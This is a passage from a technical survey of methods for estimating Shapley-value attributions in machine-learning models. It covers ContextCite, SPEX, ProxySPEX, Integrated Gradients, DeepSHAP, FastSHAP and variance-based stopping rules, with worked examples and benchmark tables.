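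The results are Owen values, which differ from the Shapley values of the words because they average only over orders that keep the words of each sentence together and the sentences of each document together. The method can also miss relevant text when several documents contain the same answer, because they share the credit and each may fall below the threshold.

TextGenSHAP has the model generate an answer for each coalition of text units and treats the units as voters electing an answer. A unit gets credit when adding it makes an answer more probable. Most coalitions lead to one of a few answers, so the algorithm stores earlier answers in a tree and checks in one pass whether the model would produce one of them again. It generates text token by token only if this check fails.

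Enouen and colleagues timed 100 orders over ten documents on one graphics processor. For the language model T5-XXL, plain permutation sampling took 20.3 hours. Refinement reduced this to 1.96 hours in the fastest setting, and the answer tree reduced it to 1.10 hours. For the smaller T5-large, the times were 12.3 hours, 49 minutes and 10 minutes, respectively.

Naudot and colleagues test another shortcut, which computes Shapley values within a sliding window of neighbouring features and leaves all other features in place. With 100 features and windows of three, this takes at most 784 model calls. Like leave-one-out, it can give zero scores to two distant sentences that state the same fact.

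### Sparse linear fits

An answer often depends on only a few sentences of a long text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use this in ContextCite, which explains a generated statement with far fewer calls than there are sentences. It draws $m$ coalitions, with every subset of the sentences equally likely, and computes the probability $p$ of the original statement for each. It then converts each probability into $y=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which has no upper or lower limit and therefore suits a linear function better. Finally it fits the weights with LASSO, a regression that penalises large coefficients:

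$$\min_{w,\,b}\ \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\Bigl(y_j-b-\sum_{i\in S_j}w_i\Bigr)^2+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^d|w_i|$$

The weight $w_i$ is the attribution of sentence $i$. In one example, 32 coalitions were used to attribute an answer about the weather in Antarctica to 98 sentences. Ordinary regression has no unique solution here, since infinitely many sets of 98 weights fit 32 values perfectly. The penalty $\lambda$ favours solutions in which most weights are exactly zero. Two sentences accounted for most of the answer, and removing both had about the same effect as the sum of the effects of removing each alone. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses the same procedure for tokens and gives the same reason why it needs little computation.

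Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini with up to 1,000 examples from each of three data sets, two for question answering and one for news summaries. They removed random sets of sentences and checked whether the summed weights ranked the resulting probabilities correctly. With 32 coalitions, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out and scores based on attention, gradients or similarity of meaning. They also hid malicious instructions in the text, which ContextCite ranked first more than 95 per cent of the time.

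A high weight means that a sentence led the model to its statement, whether or not the sentence supports it. If the model misreads a sentence, ContextCite should still give that sentence a high weight. This makes ContextCite useful for finding errors, but its output needs a further check before it can serve as a list of citations.

LASSO weights are not Shapley values either. Without the penalty, a linear fit that weights all coalitions equally gives Banzhaf values, which are plain averages of a feature's marginal contributions over all coalitions. In the three-feature example, these are 0.425, 0.375 and 0.275, which add up to 1.075 instead of 1. The penalty then shrinks them.

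### SPEX finds interactions

A linear function cannot describe how words change each other's meaning. Kang and colleagues give the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Suppose a model's score for positive sentiment is 2 for the full sentence, −2 if only one of "never" and "fails" is missing, and 1 if both are missing. With these two words as the features, each has a Shapley value of 0.5. These values are exact, but they don't show that either word alone makes the score negative.

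The Fourier expansion from the previous section represents this directly. The two single-word coefficients are −0.25 each, and the coefficient of the pair is 1.75. For 100 words there are $2^{100}$ coefficients, but SPEX assumes that only a few are large and that these involve few words each. It searches for them with designed masks, where a mask specifies which features to keep:

1. Draw eight random sets of features. There are 256 ways to choose some of the eight. For each, keep the features that lie in an odd number of the chosen sets, remove the rest, and evaluate $v$.
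2. Apply the Fourier transform to the 256 results. This gives 256 sums, and every coefficient $\beta_T$ enters exactly one of them. Which one depends on whether the group $T$ shares an odd or even number of features with each of the eight sets. If few coefficients are large, many sums contain only one large coefficient.
3. Repeat the evaluations with shifted masks. A shift takes a fixed set $P$ and reverses the state of its features in all 256 masks, so that present features become absent and absent ones present. This changes the sign of $\beta_T$ if $T$ and $P$ share an odd number of features.
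4. Use the pattern of sign changes to identify the group behind each large coefficient.
5. Subtract the coefficients found so far from every sum they enter. Some sums that contained two large coefficients now contain one, so return to step 4 until nothing new appears.

SPEX runs the first three steps with three separate collections of eight sets, because two coefficients that fall in the same sum in one collection will usually fall in different sums in another.

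In the simplest case, step 4 identifies a single word. The words are numbered in binary, and the first shift contains all words whose first digit is 1, the second all those whose second digit is 1, and so on. Word 5 is 101, so its coefficient changes sign under the first and third shifts. This scheme fails for pairs, because a pair can have the same pattern of sign changes as a single word. For words 3 (011) and 5 (101) together, the two changes under the third shift cancel, which leaves 110, the pattern for word 6.

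SPEX therefore takes its shifts from a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code used in digital communication. This gives small groups distinct patterns and lets the decoder correct some wrong signs, which occur because each sum also contains many small coefficients. In the standard setting, basic decoding is guaranteed to succeed if the group's size plus the number of wrong signs is at most five. This takes 40 shifts for about 100 features. There are 79 million groups of up to five features out of 100, so telling them apart would take at least 27 yes-or-no answers even if every sign were correct.

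With the unshifted masks, 93 to 215 features require $3\times256\times41=31{,}488$ evaluations. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports about 20,000 for 100 features. A smaller setting with six random sets per collection needs 7,872 evaluations but can separate fewer coefficients. The number of evaluations grows only logarithmically with the number of features, reaching 43,008 in the standard setting for texts of 1,000 to 2,000 words.

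### R-squared on held-out masks

Nobody can compute the exact coefficients for such long texts, so Kang and colleagues test whether the surrogate predicts the value function on masks that it was not fitted to. They draw 10,000 random test masks per input and compute

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_S\,[v(S)-\hat v(S)]^2}{\sum_S\,[v(S)-\bar v]^2},$$

where $\hat v$ is the surrogate and $\bar v$ is the average value. A perfect surrogate scores 1, and a surrogate that always predicts the average scores 0. They call this measure faithfulness, but it covers only random masks, which remove about half of the text. It does not directly measure how the model processed the complete text.

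The film reviews have words as features, and the model is DistilBERT. HotpotQA contains questions that require information from several Wikipedia articles, with sentences as features. DROP contains questions about a paragraph that require counting, adding or sorting, with words as features. For both question sets the model is Llama-3.2-3B. The linear fit estimates Banzhaf values, and the last column uses KernelSHAP:

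| Data | Features | SPEX | Linear fit | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 16–31 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Film reviews | 64–127 | 0.87 | 0.66 | −1.17 |
| Film reviews | 256–511 | 0.76 | 0.62 | −6.77 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |
| DROP | 128–255 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| DROP | 256–511 | 0.48 | 0.44 | −5.29 |

SPEX's advantage over the linear fit ranges from large to barely noticeable, and SPEX leaves half of the variance unexplained on the longer DROP paragraphs.

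Even exact Shapley values can score below zero, so the negative scores in the last column do not show that KernelSHAP estimated the values badly. Shapley values must add up to the difference between the full and the empty input, which can make them poor predictors for inputs with only some features present. In the "never fails" example, the exact values predict 1.5 when only one word is present, but the true value is −2, and $R^2$ over the four coalitions is −0.92.

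Exact Shapley values can fit the outputs of randomly masked texts even worse when the texts are longer. Suppose the output is the square of the share of words present. By symmetry, each of $d$ words has a Shapley value of $1/d$. With half of the words present, these values predict 0.5, but the output is 0.25. Nearly all random masks of a long text keep about half of the words, so the output varies little while the error stays near 0.25. The $R^2$ of the exact Shapley values is about −2.4 with 16 words and −98 with 400.

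KernelSHAP's estimates for long texts may also be inaccurate, but $R^2$ cannot separate that error from the effect just described. $R^2$ is a fair test for SPEX and linear fits, which aim to predict the model's output under random masks, but not for Shapley values, which were not designed for that purpose.

### ProxySPEX lets trees find the interactions

ProxySPEX achieves the same $R^2$ as SPEX with about a tenth of the evaluations, or roughly 2,000 for 100 features. It replaces the designed masks and the decoding with a standard machine-learning method:

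1. Draw random masks, with every coalition equally likely, and evaluate $v$ on them.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees, a sequence of decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of those before it.
3. Calculate the trees' Fourier coefficients and keep the largest. About 200 were enough in tests on film reviews and image captions.
4. Estimate the selected coefficients again by regression on the original evaluations, if this improves the predictions in cross-validation.

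Step 3 is an exact calculation that starts at the leaves. If a tree tests whether feature $i$ is present, let $a_T$ and $b_T$ be the coefficients for a set of features $T$ in the branches without and with $i$, respectively. The combined tree's coefficient is $(a_T+b_T)/2$ for $T$ and $(a_T-b_T)/2$ for $T \cup \{i\}$.

For example, a tree might test "never" first and then "fails". Without "never", the output is 1 or −2, so the branch has a constant of −0.5 and a coefficient of 1.5 for "fails". With "never", the output is −2 or 2, so the constant is 0 and the coefficient is −2. The pair's coefficient is half the difference between the two branches' coefficients for "fails", which is $(1.5+2)/2=1.75$, as before. The formula in the previous section converts the tree's coefficients into Shapley values. OddSHAP uses trees in a similar way to select its terms.

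Because trees add one feature at a time, they find an interaction efficiently if its parts also matter on their own. Butler and colleagues call such interactions hierarchical and looked for them in 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images. They ran SPEX until its $R^2$ exceeded 0.9 and took the largest coefficients, each of which belongs to a group of features. They then removed one feature at a time from each group and found that the smaller group's coefficient was also among the largest more than 80 per cent of the time on average. A sparse surrogate could already fit these inputs well, and less regular inputs may behave differently.

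The numbers chosen for "never fails" are an exception because the pair has a large coefficient and each word alone has a small one. Splitting on "never" alone therefore explains only 2 per cent of the variance, and a tree fitted with hundreds of noisy alternative splits may never use it. Butler and colleagues confirmed this weakness by showing that boosted trees performed poorly on artificial functions made of ten random five-way interactions with no lower-order terms.

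The main ProxySPEX comparison used film reviews and DROP paragraphs of 256 to 512 words, HotpotQA texts of 64 to 128 sentences, and captioned images with 60 to 85 patches and words. The budgets ranged from $2d\log_2 d$ to $8d\log_2 d$ evaluations, or about 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 features. ProxySPEX's $R^2$ was about 15 to 25 per cent higher than LASSO's on average, and the gap widened with larger budgets. Because fitting the trees also takes time, the total running time needed to match SPEX fell by a factor of only three for DistilBERT and five for the image model.

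### Does the sparsity hold for larger models?

Three papers support the assumption that few interactions matter. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) found that few mattered in a dozen combinations of models and data sets, with models of up to 14 billion parameters. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) reports the same pattern for several language models, with 20 inputs per setting. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), the strongest 3 to 5 per cent of interactions nearly reproduced a model's output on every possible mask.

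Checking every mask is only possible with few features, and a percentage measured on short inputs is a weak guide to longer ones. Five per cent of all interactions is about 50 with ten features but more than $10^{28}$ with 100, and SPEX can recover only a few hundred. The $R^2$ values for long texts are therefore better evidence for SPEX, and they show that the assumption holds well for film reviews and less well for question answering.

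A case study with GPT-4o mini tested an interaction by rewriting the text instead of masking it. The model got a harmless version of the trolley problem wrong 92 per cent of the time. Shapley values attributed most of the error to the two occurrences of "trolley", while SPEX attributed most of it to an interaction between those two words, "pulling" and "lever". Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) report in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* that replacing "trolley" with a synonym made little difference, but replacing all four words brought the failure rate close to zero. This is good evidence that the words mattered together, although replacing four other words would have been a useful comparison.

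Estimating interactions is not always worth the extra computation. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) searched for the five internal components of Llama 3.1 8B that matter most for mathematics. A sparse linear method with 300 evaluations did about as well as ProxySPEX with 500. ProxySPEX normally uses ten times as many, so the comparison is weak evidence of its best performance, but it suggests that a linear fit can be enough to find a few important features. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) criticises the small number of data sets in the SPEX tests and doubts that people can easily use its output. SPEX returned an average of 114 coefficients for reviews of 128 to 255 words, which is a long list to read.

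For a text of 100 sentences and a model that takes one second per call, ContextCite takes 30 seconds to four minutes, ProxySPEX up to an hour and a half, and SPEX almost nine hours in its standard setting. ContextCite is the sensible starting point for finding the source of a statement. If its linear function poorly predicts the model's output under new masks, interactions between sentences are one likely reason, and ProxySPEX is worth the extra calls.

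## Can gradients or a trained explainer replace repeated model calls?

The estimators described so far evaluate the model on hundreds or thousands of coalitions for every new input. Gradient methods avoid this by using a neural network's derivatives, which are available for all features at once. Amortised methods train a second network to output the attributions, so most of the model calls happen once, during training.

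### Integrated Gradients

A model's gradient at an input measures how fast the output changes as each feature changes. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train neural networks, computes it for all $d$ features in about the time a few model calls take. For a linear model, the gradient is the vector of coefficients, so multiplying each coefficient by its feature's difference from the baseline gives exact Shapley values.

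For other models, the gradient describes only how the output changes very close to the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of $f(x)=1-\max(0,1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so an attribution based on it would give $x$, the only feature, no credit for the output.

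Their method, Integrated Gradients, collects gradients along the straight line from the baseline $b$ to the input $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i=(x_i-b_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(b+\alpha(x-b)\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second half, so its integral is 1/2 and the attribution is $2\times\tfrac12=1$.

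The attributions always add up to $f(x)-f(b)$. By the chain rule, the integrands for all the features add up to the rate at which the output changes along the line, and integrating that rate gives the total change.

In practice, a program averages the gradients at evenly spaced points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually approximate the integral to within 5 per cent, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. They recommend adding points if the attributions don't add up to the correct total. This check takes almost no extra computation, but it can miss errors in individual attributions that cancel in the sum. For comparison, permutation sampling takes 10,000 model calls for one ordering of the pixels in a 100 by 100 image.

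Integrated Gradients needs the model's gradients, so it can't be used with services that return only text. It is also useless for decision trees, whose output is constant except where it jumps.

### A different question from the Shapley value

In 1974 Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley extended the Shapley value to games with infinitely many players of negligible size. Economists use the resulting rule to divide a project's cost among participants with different demands, and Integrated Gradients applies the same rule to a model's inputs.

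The connection becomes clear if we split each feature's change from $b_i$ to $x_i$ into many tiny steps and take the steps of all features in random order. With enough steps, all features are almost equally far along at any moment, so nearly every order follows the straight line. In the ordinary Shapley value, each feature instead changes in a single jump.

Integrating gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input can give different attributions from the Shapley value. Take $f=x_1x_2^2$ at the input (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0). Along the line, both features equal $\alpha$, so the derivatives with respect to $x_1$ and $x_2$ are $x_2^2=\alpha^2$ and $2x_1x_2=2\alpha^2$. Integrating them from 0 to 1 gives attributions of 1/3 and 2/3. The Shapley value for each feature is 1/2, because each feature alone gives an output of 0 and both together give 1. The exponent doesn't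 affect the Shapley value here, because $0^2=0$ and $1^2=1$.

Both methods average over a level $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The Shapley value can be written as

$$\phi_i=\int_0^1\mathbb{E}\bigl[v(S_\alpha\cup\{i\})-v(S_\alpha)\bigr]\,d\alpha,$$

where $S_\alpha$ contains each of the other features independently with probability $\alpha$. A particular coalition of size $s$ then has weight $\int_0^1\alpha^s(1-\alpha)^{d-s-1}d\alpha=s!\,(d-s-1)!/d!$, as in the Shapley formula. So the Shapley value switches each feature fully on with probability $\alpha$, while Integrated Gradients turns every feature partly on. In the example, the average of $x_2^2$ at level $\alpha$ is $\alpha$ in one case and $\alpha^2$ in the other.

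The two methods agree for any model that is linear in each feature when the others stay fixed, such as $3x_1+x_1x_2-2x_1x_2x_3$. For such models, averaging the output over features that are switched on or off independently gives the same result as setting each feature to its average. The methods also agree for additive models, which sum a separate function of each feature, even when those functions are nonlinear. Most neural networks belong to neither group. Coding all features as 0 or 1 does not make the methods agree, because Integrated Gradients also depends on the network's behaviour at values such as 0.5, which never occur in the data.

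For $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at the input (1, 3) with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ all the credit, while the Shapley value gives each feature 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". They had justified Integrated Gradients as the only method that follows a single path and treats interchangeable features equally. The Shapley value satisfies the same axioms by averaging over $d!$ paths. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) give sets of axioms that only Integrated Gradients satisfies.

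### Expected Gradients and DeepSHAP

With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives every black pixel an attribution of zero, because $x_i-b_i=0$. A dark pupil gets no credit even if the classifier recognised the animal by its eyes. Expected Gradients reduces this problem by averaging over baselines from the training data:

$$\text{EG}_i=\mathbb{E}_{b,\alpha}\Bigl[(x_i-b_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(b+\alpha(x-b)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

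A program can draw a new baseline and a new $\alpha$ for each gradient. On average, the attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output over the training data.

Expected Gradients, like the interventional value function, draws its baselines independently of the input. It also assumes that the model's gradients are meaningful on blends of two examples, such as a dog faded into a car. If the model is additive, or linear in each feature separately, the attributions equal the interventional Shapley values. For other models, the two usually differ no matter how many samples are used.

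DeepSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed with KernelSHAP, aims to approximate Shapley values. It builds on DeepLIFT, a method that compares a network's activations for the input with those for a baseline. At each non-linear unit, DeepLIFT divides the change in the unit's output by the change in its input. It then multiplies these ratios backwards through the layers as if they were derivatives. DeepSHAP averages the results over several baselines and assumes that the features are independent and that each unit is close to linear between its baseline value and its value for the input.

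The ratios do not obey the chain rule, so the attributions can depend on how someone built the network. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with two networks that give identical outputs for every input:

$$A=\max\bigl(0,\ \max(0,x_1)-1-\max(0,x_2)\bigr)$$
$$B=\max\bigl(0,\ \max(0,x_1-1)-\max(0,x_2)\bigr)$$

When the input changes from the baseline (0, 0) to (3, 1), the output rises from 0 to 1. In $A$ the outer unit's input rises from −1 to 1, so its ratio is 1/2 and DeepLIFT returns 1.5 and −0.5. In $B$ that input rises from 0 to 1, so the ratio is 1 and DeepLIFT returns 2 and −1. Integrated Gradients and the exact Shapley values are both 1.5 and −0.5 for either network.

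### Does the path matter, or only the baseline?

The line from a black image to a photograph passes through unnaturally dark versions of the photograph, where the classifier's gradients may be unreliable. Several recent methods therefore follow curved paths produced by generative models, which turn random noise into realistic images. They reported large gains over Integrated Gradients, but they also replaced the black baseline with noise. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, separate the two changes by writing any path as a straight line plus a deviation:

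$$\gamma(t)=(1-t)\,b+t\,x+\xi_t,\qquad \xi_0=\xi_1=0$$

Changing the baseline $b$ changes the total to be explained, $f(x)-f(b)$. The path deviation $\xi_t$ only affects how that total is divided between features, and it has no effect in an additive model, where features don't interact. For $f(x)=x_1x_2$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the straight line gives each feature 1/2, while a path that raises $x_1$ first gives 0 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$.

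One of these methods chooses its paths by optimal transport, which matches noise images with real images and moves each to its partner at the lowest total cost. If the cost is quadratic, meaning the squared speed added up over time, the best paths are straight. With $D=x-b$, the cost of a path is

$$\int_0^1\lVert D+\dot\xi_t\rVert^2dt=\lVert D\rVert^2+\int_0^1\lVert\dot\xi_t\rVert^2dt,$$

because the cross term equals $2D\cdot(\xi_1-\xi_0)=0$. Straightening a path keeps its endpoints and lowers its cost. Exact quadratic optimal transport is therefore the same as Integrated Gradients from the matched noise image. Trained generators only approximate it, so their paths still bend, and experiments have to show whether the bends help.

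Kavak and Wachinger compared four versions that differ in one step at a time:

- **Generated path:** from the noise image that the generator recovers for the input.
- **Straight line:** between the same two endpoints.
- **Swapped noise:** a straight line from the noise image recovered for a different input.
- **Random noise:** a straight line from new Gaussian noise, clipped to the range of pixel values, without a generator.

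They used two generators: PixelDiT, whose paths are fairly straight, and a diffusion model from OpenAI with more curved paths. For each of two classifiers, the convolutional network ResNet-50 and the transformer PVT-v2-B2, they explained 1,000 ImageNet images, 1,480 pet photographs and 1,020 flower photographs. Five measures concern faithfulness, three concern whether the credit falls on the object, and one concerns whether the attribution changes with the class being explained. The flower data have no object outlines, which leaves 48 tests per comparison. The entries below count significant wins, tests without a significant difference, and significant losses:

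| Comparison | PixelDiT | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line against generated path | 10 / 25 / 13 | 33 / 12 / 3 |
| Swapped noise against the input's own noise | 16 / 28 / 4 | 17 / 28 / 3 |
| Random noise against generated path | 23 / 20 / 5 | 40 / 8 / 0 |

Straightening the diffusion model's paths clearly improved the attributions. With PixelDiT, the generated paths did better in all six tests on one faithfulness measure, but the straight lines did better in all six on class sensitivity. Random noise did better than the complete generative method with both generators, so a generator seems to use extra computation to produce what is in effect a noise baseline.

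Kavak and Wachinger then averaged Integrated Gradients over 16 random Gaussian baselines. The deletion and insertion scores below measure how the prediction changes as the highest-ranked pixels disappear or appear. They are averages over the three data sets and two classifiers:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 0.264 | 0.277 |
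| Expected Gradients | 0.174 | 0.372 |
| Generated path, diffusion model | 0.156 | 0.320 |
| Generated path, PixelDiT | 0.136 | 0.335 |
| One Gaussian baseline | 0.127 | 0.347 |
| One Gaussian baseline, 16 random paths | 0.099 | 0.417 |
| 16 Gaussian baselines, straight lines | 0.090 | 0.458 |

Averaging over 16 baselines ranked first among 15 methods on seven of the nine measures. It uses about 1,600 gradients per image, 16 times as many as the generated paths. The single Gaussian baseline is therefore a fairer comparison with the generated paths, and it still had better deletion and insertion scores than both. With the same number of gradients, averaging over 16 baselines beat averaging over random paths in 40 of 48 tests and lost in one.

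The black baseline's poor scores may be partly due to the test, which replaces pixels with the average colour of the training images. That colour is close to the mean of the Gaussian noise and far from black. The replacement colour should matter less for the comparison with generated paths, which also start from noise.

Two of the generative methods have other problems. DDPath's published algorithm averages gradients without multiplying them by the length of each step, so for $f(x)=x$ between 0 and 1/2 it returns 1 instead of 1/2. DiffIG guides its paths with a model trained on nearly the same score that later evaluates them, although it kept 96 to 99 per cent of its best score without this guidance. Kavak and Wachinger did not test methods whose paths run through the compressed image space of an autoencoder, so curved paths may still help there. They also did not compare any attributions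 with exact Shapley values, so their results do not measure estimation error.

### FastSHAP trains a network to explain

Amortising a cost means spreading it over many uses. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, train a network $\phi_\theta$ that takes an input $x$ and a class $y$ and outputs all $d$ attributions in a single pass. Computing exact Shapley values as training examples would take too long, so they use the regression that also underlies KernelSHAP:

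$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\Bigl[\Bigl(v_{x,y}(S)-v_{x,y}(\text{none})-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_{\theta,i}(x,y)\Bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Each training step draws some inputs and, for each input, a few coalitions $S$ with probabilities proportional to KernelSHAP's weights $\mu(|S|)$. It then evaluates $v$ on them and adjusts the network to reduce the squared error.

For a single input and class, the inner average is the weighted squared error that Charnes and colleagues studied. Among attributions with the correct total, only the Shapley values minimise it. A sufficiently flexible network can reach this minimum for every input, which also minimises the average over inputs, so the network with the lowest possible loss outputs exact Shapley values. Real training falls short because data are limited and optimisation is imperfect.

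FastSHAP can enforce the correct total by dividing any gap equally among the features. If the network outputs 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10 for the three-feature example, the total is 0.85 instead of 1. Adding 0.05 to each gives 0.50, 0.35 and 0.15, and the squared distance from the exact values of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 falls from 0.0275 to 0.02. This correction never increases the distance, because it moves the estimate perpendicularly onto the plane of all attributions with the correct total, which contains the exact values. On census data, using the correction throughout training and explanation reduced the average distance from 0.050 to 0.023.

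On tabular data with 12 to 96 features, permutation sampling with reversed orders needed 200 to 500 evaluations per input to match FastSHAP's accuracy, and KernelSHAP needed up to 2,000. FastSHAP therefore saves many evaluations, but its accuracy is moderate, since 500 evaluations cover only about five orders when there are 96 features.

The following times are for 1,000 images from Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet, on one graphics processor. FastSHAP and KernelSHAP divided each image into 196 patches. Both used a value function that approximates the conditional one, with an extra network trained to reproduce the classifier's output from masked images. The training times include this network:

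| Method | Training | Explaining 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | 220 minutes | 0.04 minutes |
| Integrated Gradients | none | 0.92 minutes |
| DeepSHAP | none | 6.0 minutes |
| KernelSHAP | 73 minutes | 586 minutes |

At these speeds, the time spent training FastSHAP is recovered after about 250 images if the alternative is KernelSHAP, but only after about 250,000 if it is Integrated Gradients. Training an explainer therefore makes sense for someone who wants Shapley values for thousands of similar inputs. If speed is the only concern, gradients are usually enough.

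### Training on noisy estimates

In *Stochastic Amortization*, Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024) use a simpler loss. They run an ordinary estimator briefly on each training input and train a network to predict its noisy results by least squares. In the three-feature example, a single random order gives feature 1 a contribution of 0.5 with probability 2/3 and 0.2 with probability 1/3. The network isn't given the order, so the prediction that minimizes its expected squared error is the mean, 0.40, which is the exact Shapley value.

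For unbiased labels, the expected loss is the network's squared distance from the exact values plus the variance of the labels. The variance doesn't depend on the network, so it slows training without changing the best solution. Biased labels do change the best solution, because the network learns their average, which differs from the exact values. In one set of experiments, labels from an estimator with a persistent bias led to poor attributions.

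A vision transformer trained on Imagenette images with 196 patches, using KernelSHAP estimates as labels, predicted attributions much more accurately than the labels themselves. Its predictions were about as accurate as KernelSHAP with 10,000 to 40,000 evaluations per image, roughly ten times as many as were used to compute the labels. Similar images have similar attributions, so the network can average out the noise in the labels across images.

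Covert and colleagues also compared the two approaches with equal computation. KernelSHAP used 2,440 evaluations per image, while the network's training labels used 2,257 to make up for the training time. The trained network had lower errors than KernelSHAP for data sets of 250 to 10,000 images, and its advantage was larger on larger sets. Its accuracy was similar to FastSHAP's. The method can fail if the labels are too noisy, and it is hard to predict how much computation a desired accuracy will take.

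### ViaSHAP builds the explanation into the model

*Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (Alkhatib, Bresson and colleagues, 2025) introduces ViaSHAP, a method that trains one network to both make predictions and explain them. The network outputs a score for each feature and adds up the scores to make its prediction. The training loss is the prediction error plus $\beta$ times a FastSHAP-style error, which uses the network's own predictions on masked inputs as the value function.

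On 25 tabular data sets, the best version of ViaSHAP predicted about as well as the tree-based methods XGBoost and random forests. Alkhatib and colleagues compared ViaSHAP's scores with those from KernelSHAP run to convergence, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of scores are proportional. For the version without a final sigmoid or softmax function, the similarity was above 0.94 on 21 data sets and 0.68 on the worst. ViaSHAP's scores were also more accurate than those of a FastSHAP network trained to explain the same models.

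The proof that ViaSHAP's scores are exact Shapley values assumes that the FastSHAP-style error reaches zero. That requires every coalition's value to equal the sum of its members' scores, which means the features do not interact. The argument for FastSHAP does not apply to ViaSHAP, because training ViaSHAP changes the model as well as the scores. Increasing $\beta$ made the scores more accurate, possibly in part because it made the model more additive.

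The good results also depend on a fixed baseline. With an interventional value function averaged over 128 rows, the cosine similarity fell from 0.98 to 0.45 on the Adult census data and from 0.999 to 0.10 on the Abalone data. ViaSHAP is therefore an option for someone who is building a new tabular model and accepts a fixed baseline, but it cannot explain an existing model.

### Inputs unlike the training data

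FastSHAP's guarantee covers only inputs from the training distribution. The loss doesn't directly constrain the network's output elsewhere, so an explainer trained on one hospital's X-rays may return poor attributions for images from a different scanner. Nothing in the output would reveal this, and if the method enforces the correct total, even badly wrong attributions add up correctly. Retraining the classifier can cause the same problem, because the explainer was trained to explain the old version.

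Jethani et al. and Covert et al. tested their explainers on new inputs from the same data sets, which provides little evidence about such shifts. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) offers indirect evidence from sparse autoencoders, which describe a network's internal activations as combinations of learned patterns. In a test on a small network, a fixed autoencoder's error grew steadily as the inputs gradually moved away from the training distribution, while the error of a version adapted to the new inputs stayed nearly flat. Attribution networks may well have the same weakness, but sparse autoencoders do a different job, so the result does not show how large an attribution network's errors would be.

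Users can guard against explainer errors on unusual inputs by making some model calls for each one. The explainer's attributions define a linear surrogate with known Shapley values, so the correction from Regression MSR applies and gives an unbiased estimate even if the explainer is badly wrong. With a poor explainer, the correction needs more model calls to reach a given accuracy.

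## How can an estimate be checked when the exact values are unknown?

Benchmarks can measure estimation error because their designers choose models whose exact Shapley values they can compute. Witter and colleagues and *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* used small neural networks, for which every coalition can be evaluated, and tree models, which have exact algorithms.

Exact values can also be computed for some large models other than trees. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) computes Shapley values for value functions that are products of one factor per feature. For such a function, the average marginal contribution at level $\alpha$, in the integral from the previous section, is a polynomial in $\alpha$ of degree at most $d-1$. A standard rule for numerical integration therefore gives the exact integral from $d/2$ values of $\alpha$, or 50 values for 100 features. Fewer are often enough for a close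 approximation, and an error bound gives in advance a number that will keep every score within, say, $10^{-6}$ of the exact one.

None of this provides exact values for a general neural network with 400 words as features. An estimator that relies on trees, or on a small number of interactions, could do much worse on such a network than in any benchmark. A partial remedy is to group the words into 16 blocks, compute the blocks' exact scores by enumeration, and test the estimator on those, which uses the right network but coarser features. Another is to compare the estimate with one from a much longer run. With 100 times as many model evaluations, the standard error is a tenth as large, so the long run can stand in for the exact values if the method is unbiased or nearly so.

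### Standard errors and stopping rules

In permutation sampling, a feature's score is an average over independent orders, so the spread of its contributions gives the standard error directly. KernelSHAP's scores come from a regression, and its original version reports no uncertainty. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, fill this gap with independent batches. While the main run collects its $m$ coalitions, the program also fits separate regressions to small batches of $m_0$ coalitions each. The variance across the batches, scaled down, approximates the variance of the full estimate:

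$$\text{Var}(\hat\phi_i^{(m)})\approx\frac{m_0}{m}\,\text{Var}(\hat\phi_i^{(m_0)})$$

One recommended rule is to stop sampling when the largest standard error is below a fraction $t$, such as 0.01, of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. Suppose that the scores span a range of 0.5, so the target is a standard error of 0.005, and that estimates from batches of 500 coalitions have a standard deviation of 0.03 for the noisiest feature. After 10,000 coalitions, the standard error is $0.03\sqrt{500/10{,}000}=0.0067$, which is still too high. By the same formula, the run is forecast to need 18,000 coalitions in total to reach the target. In tests of this method, such forecasts tended to be too high at first and became more accurate as samples accumulated.

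The scaling assumes that KernelSHAP's variance falls in proportion to $1/m$. Covert and Lee could not prove this, but the product of variance and sample size stayed constant in their experiments. Comparing batches cannot detect KernelSHAP's bias, but the bias seems to matter little. In 250 runs on a census prediction, almost all of the squared error came from variance.

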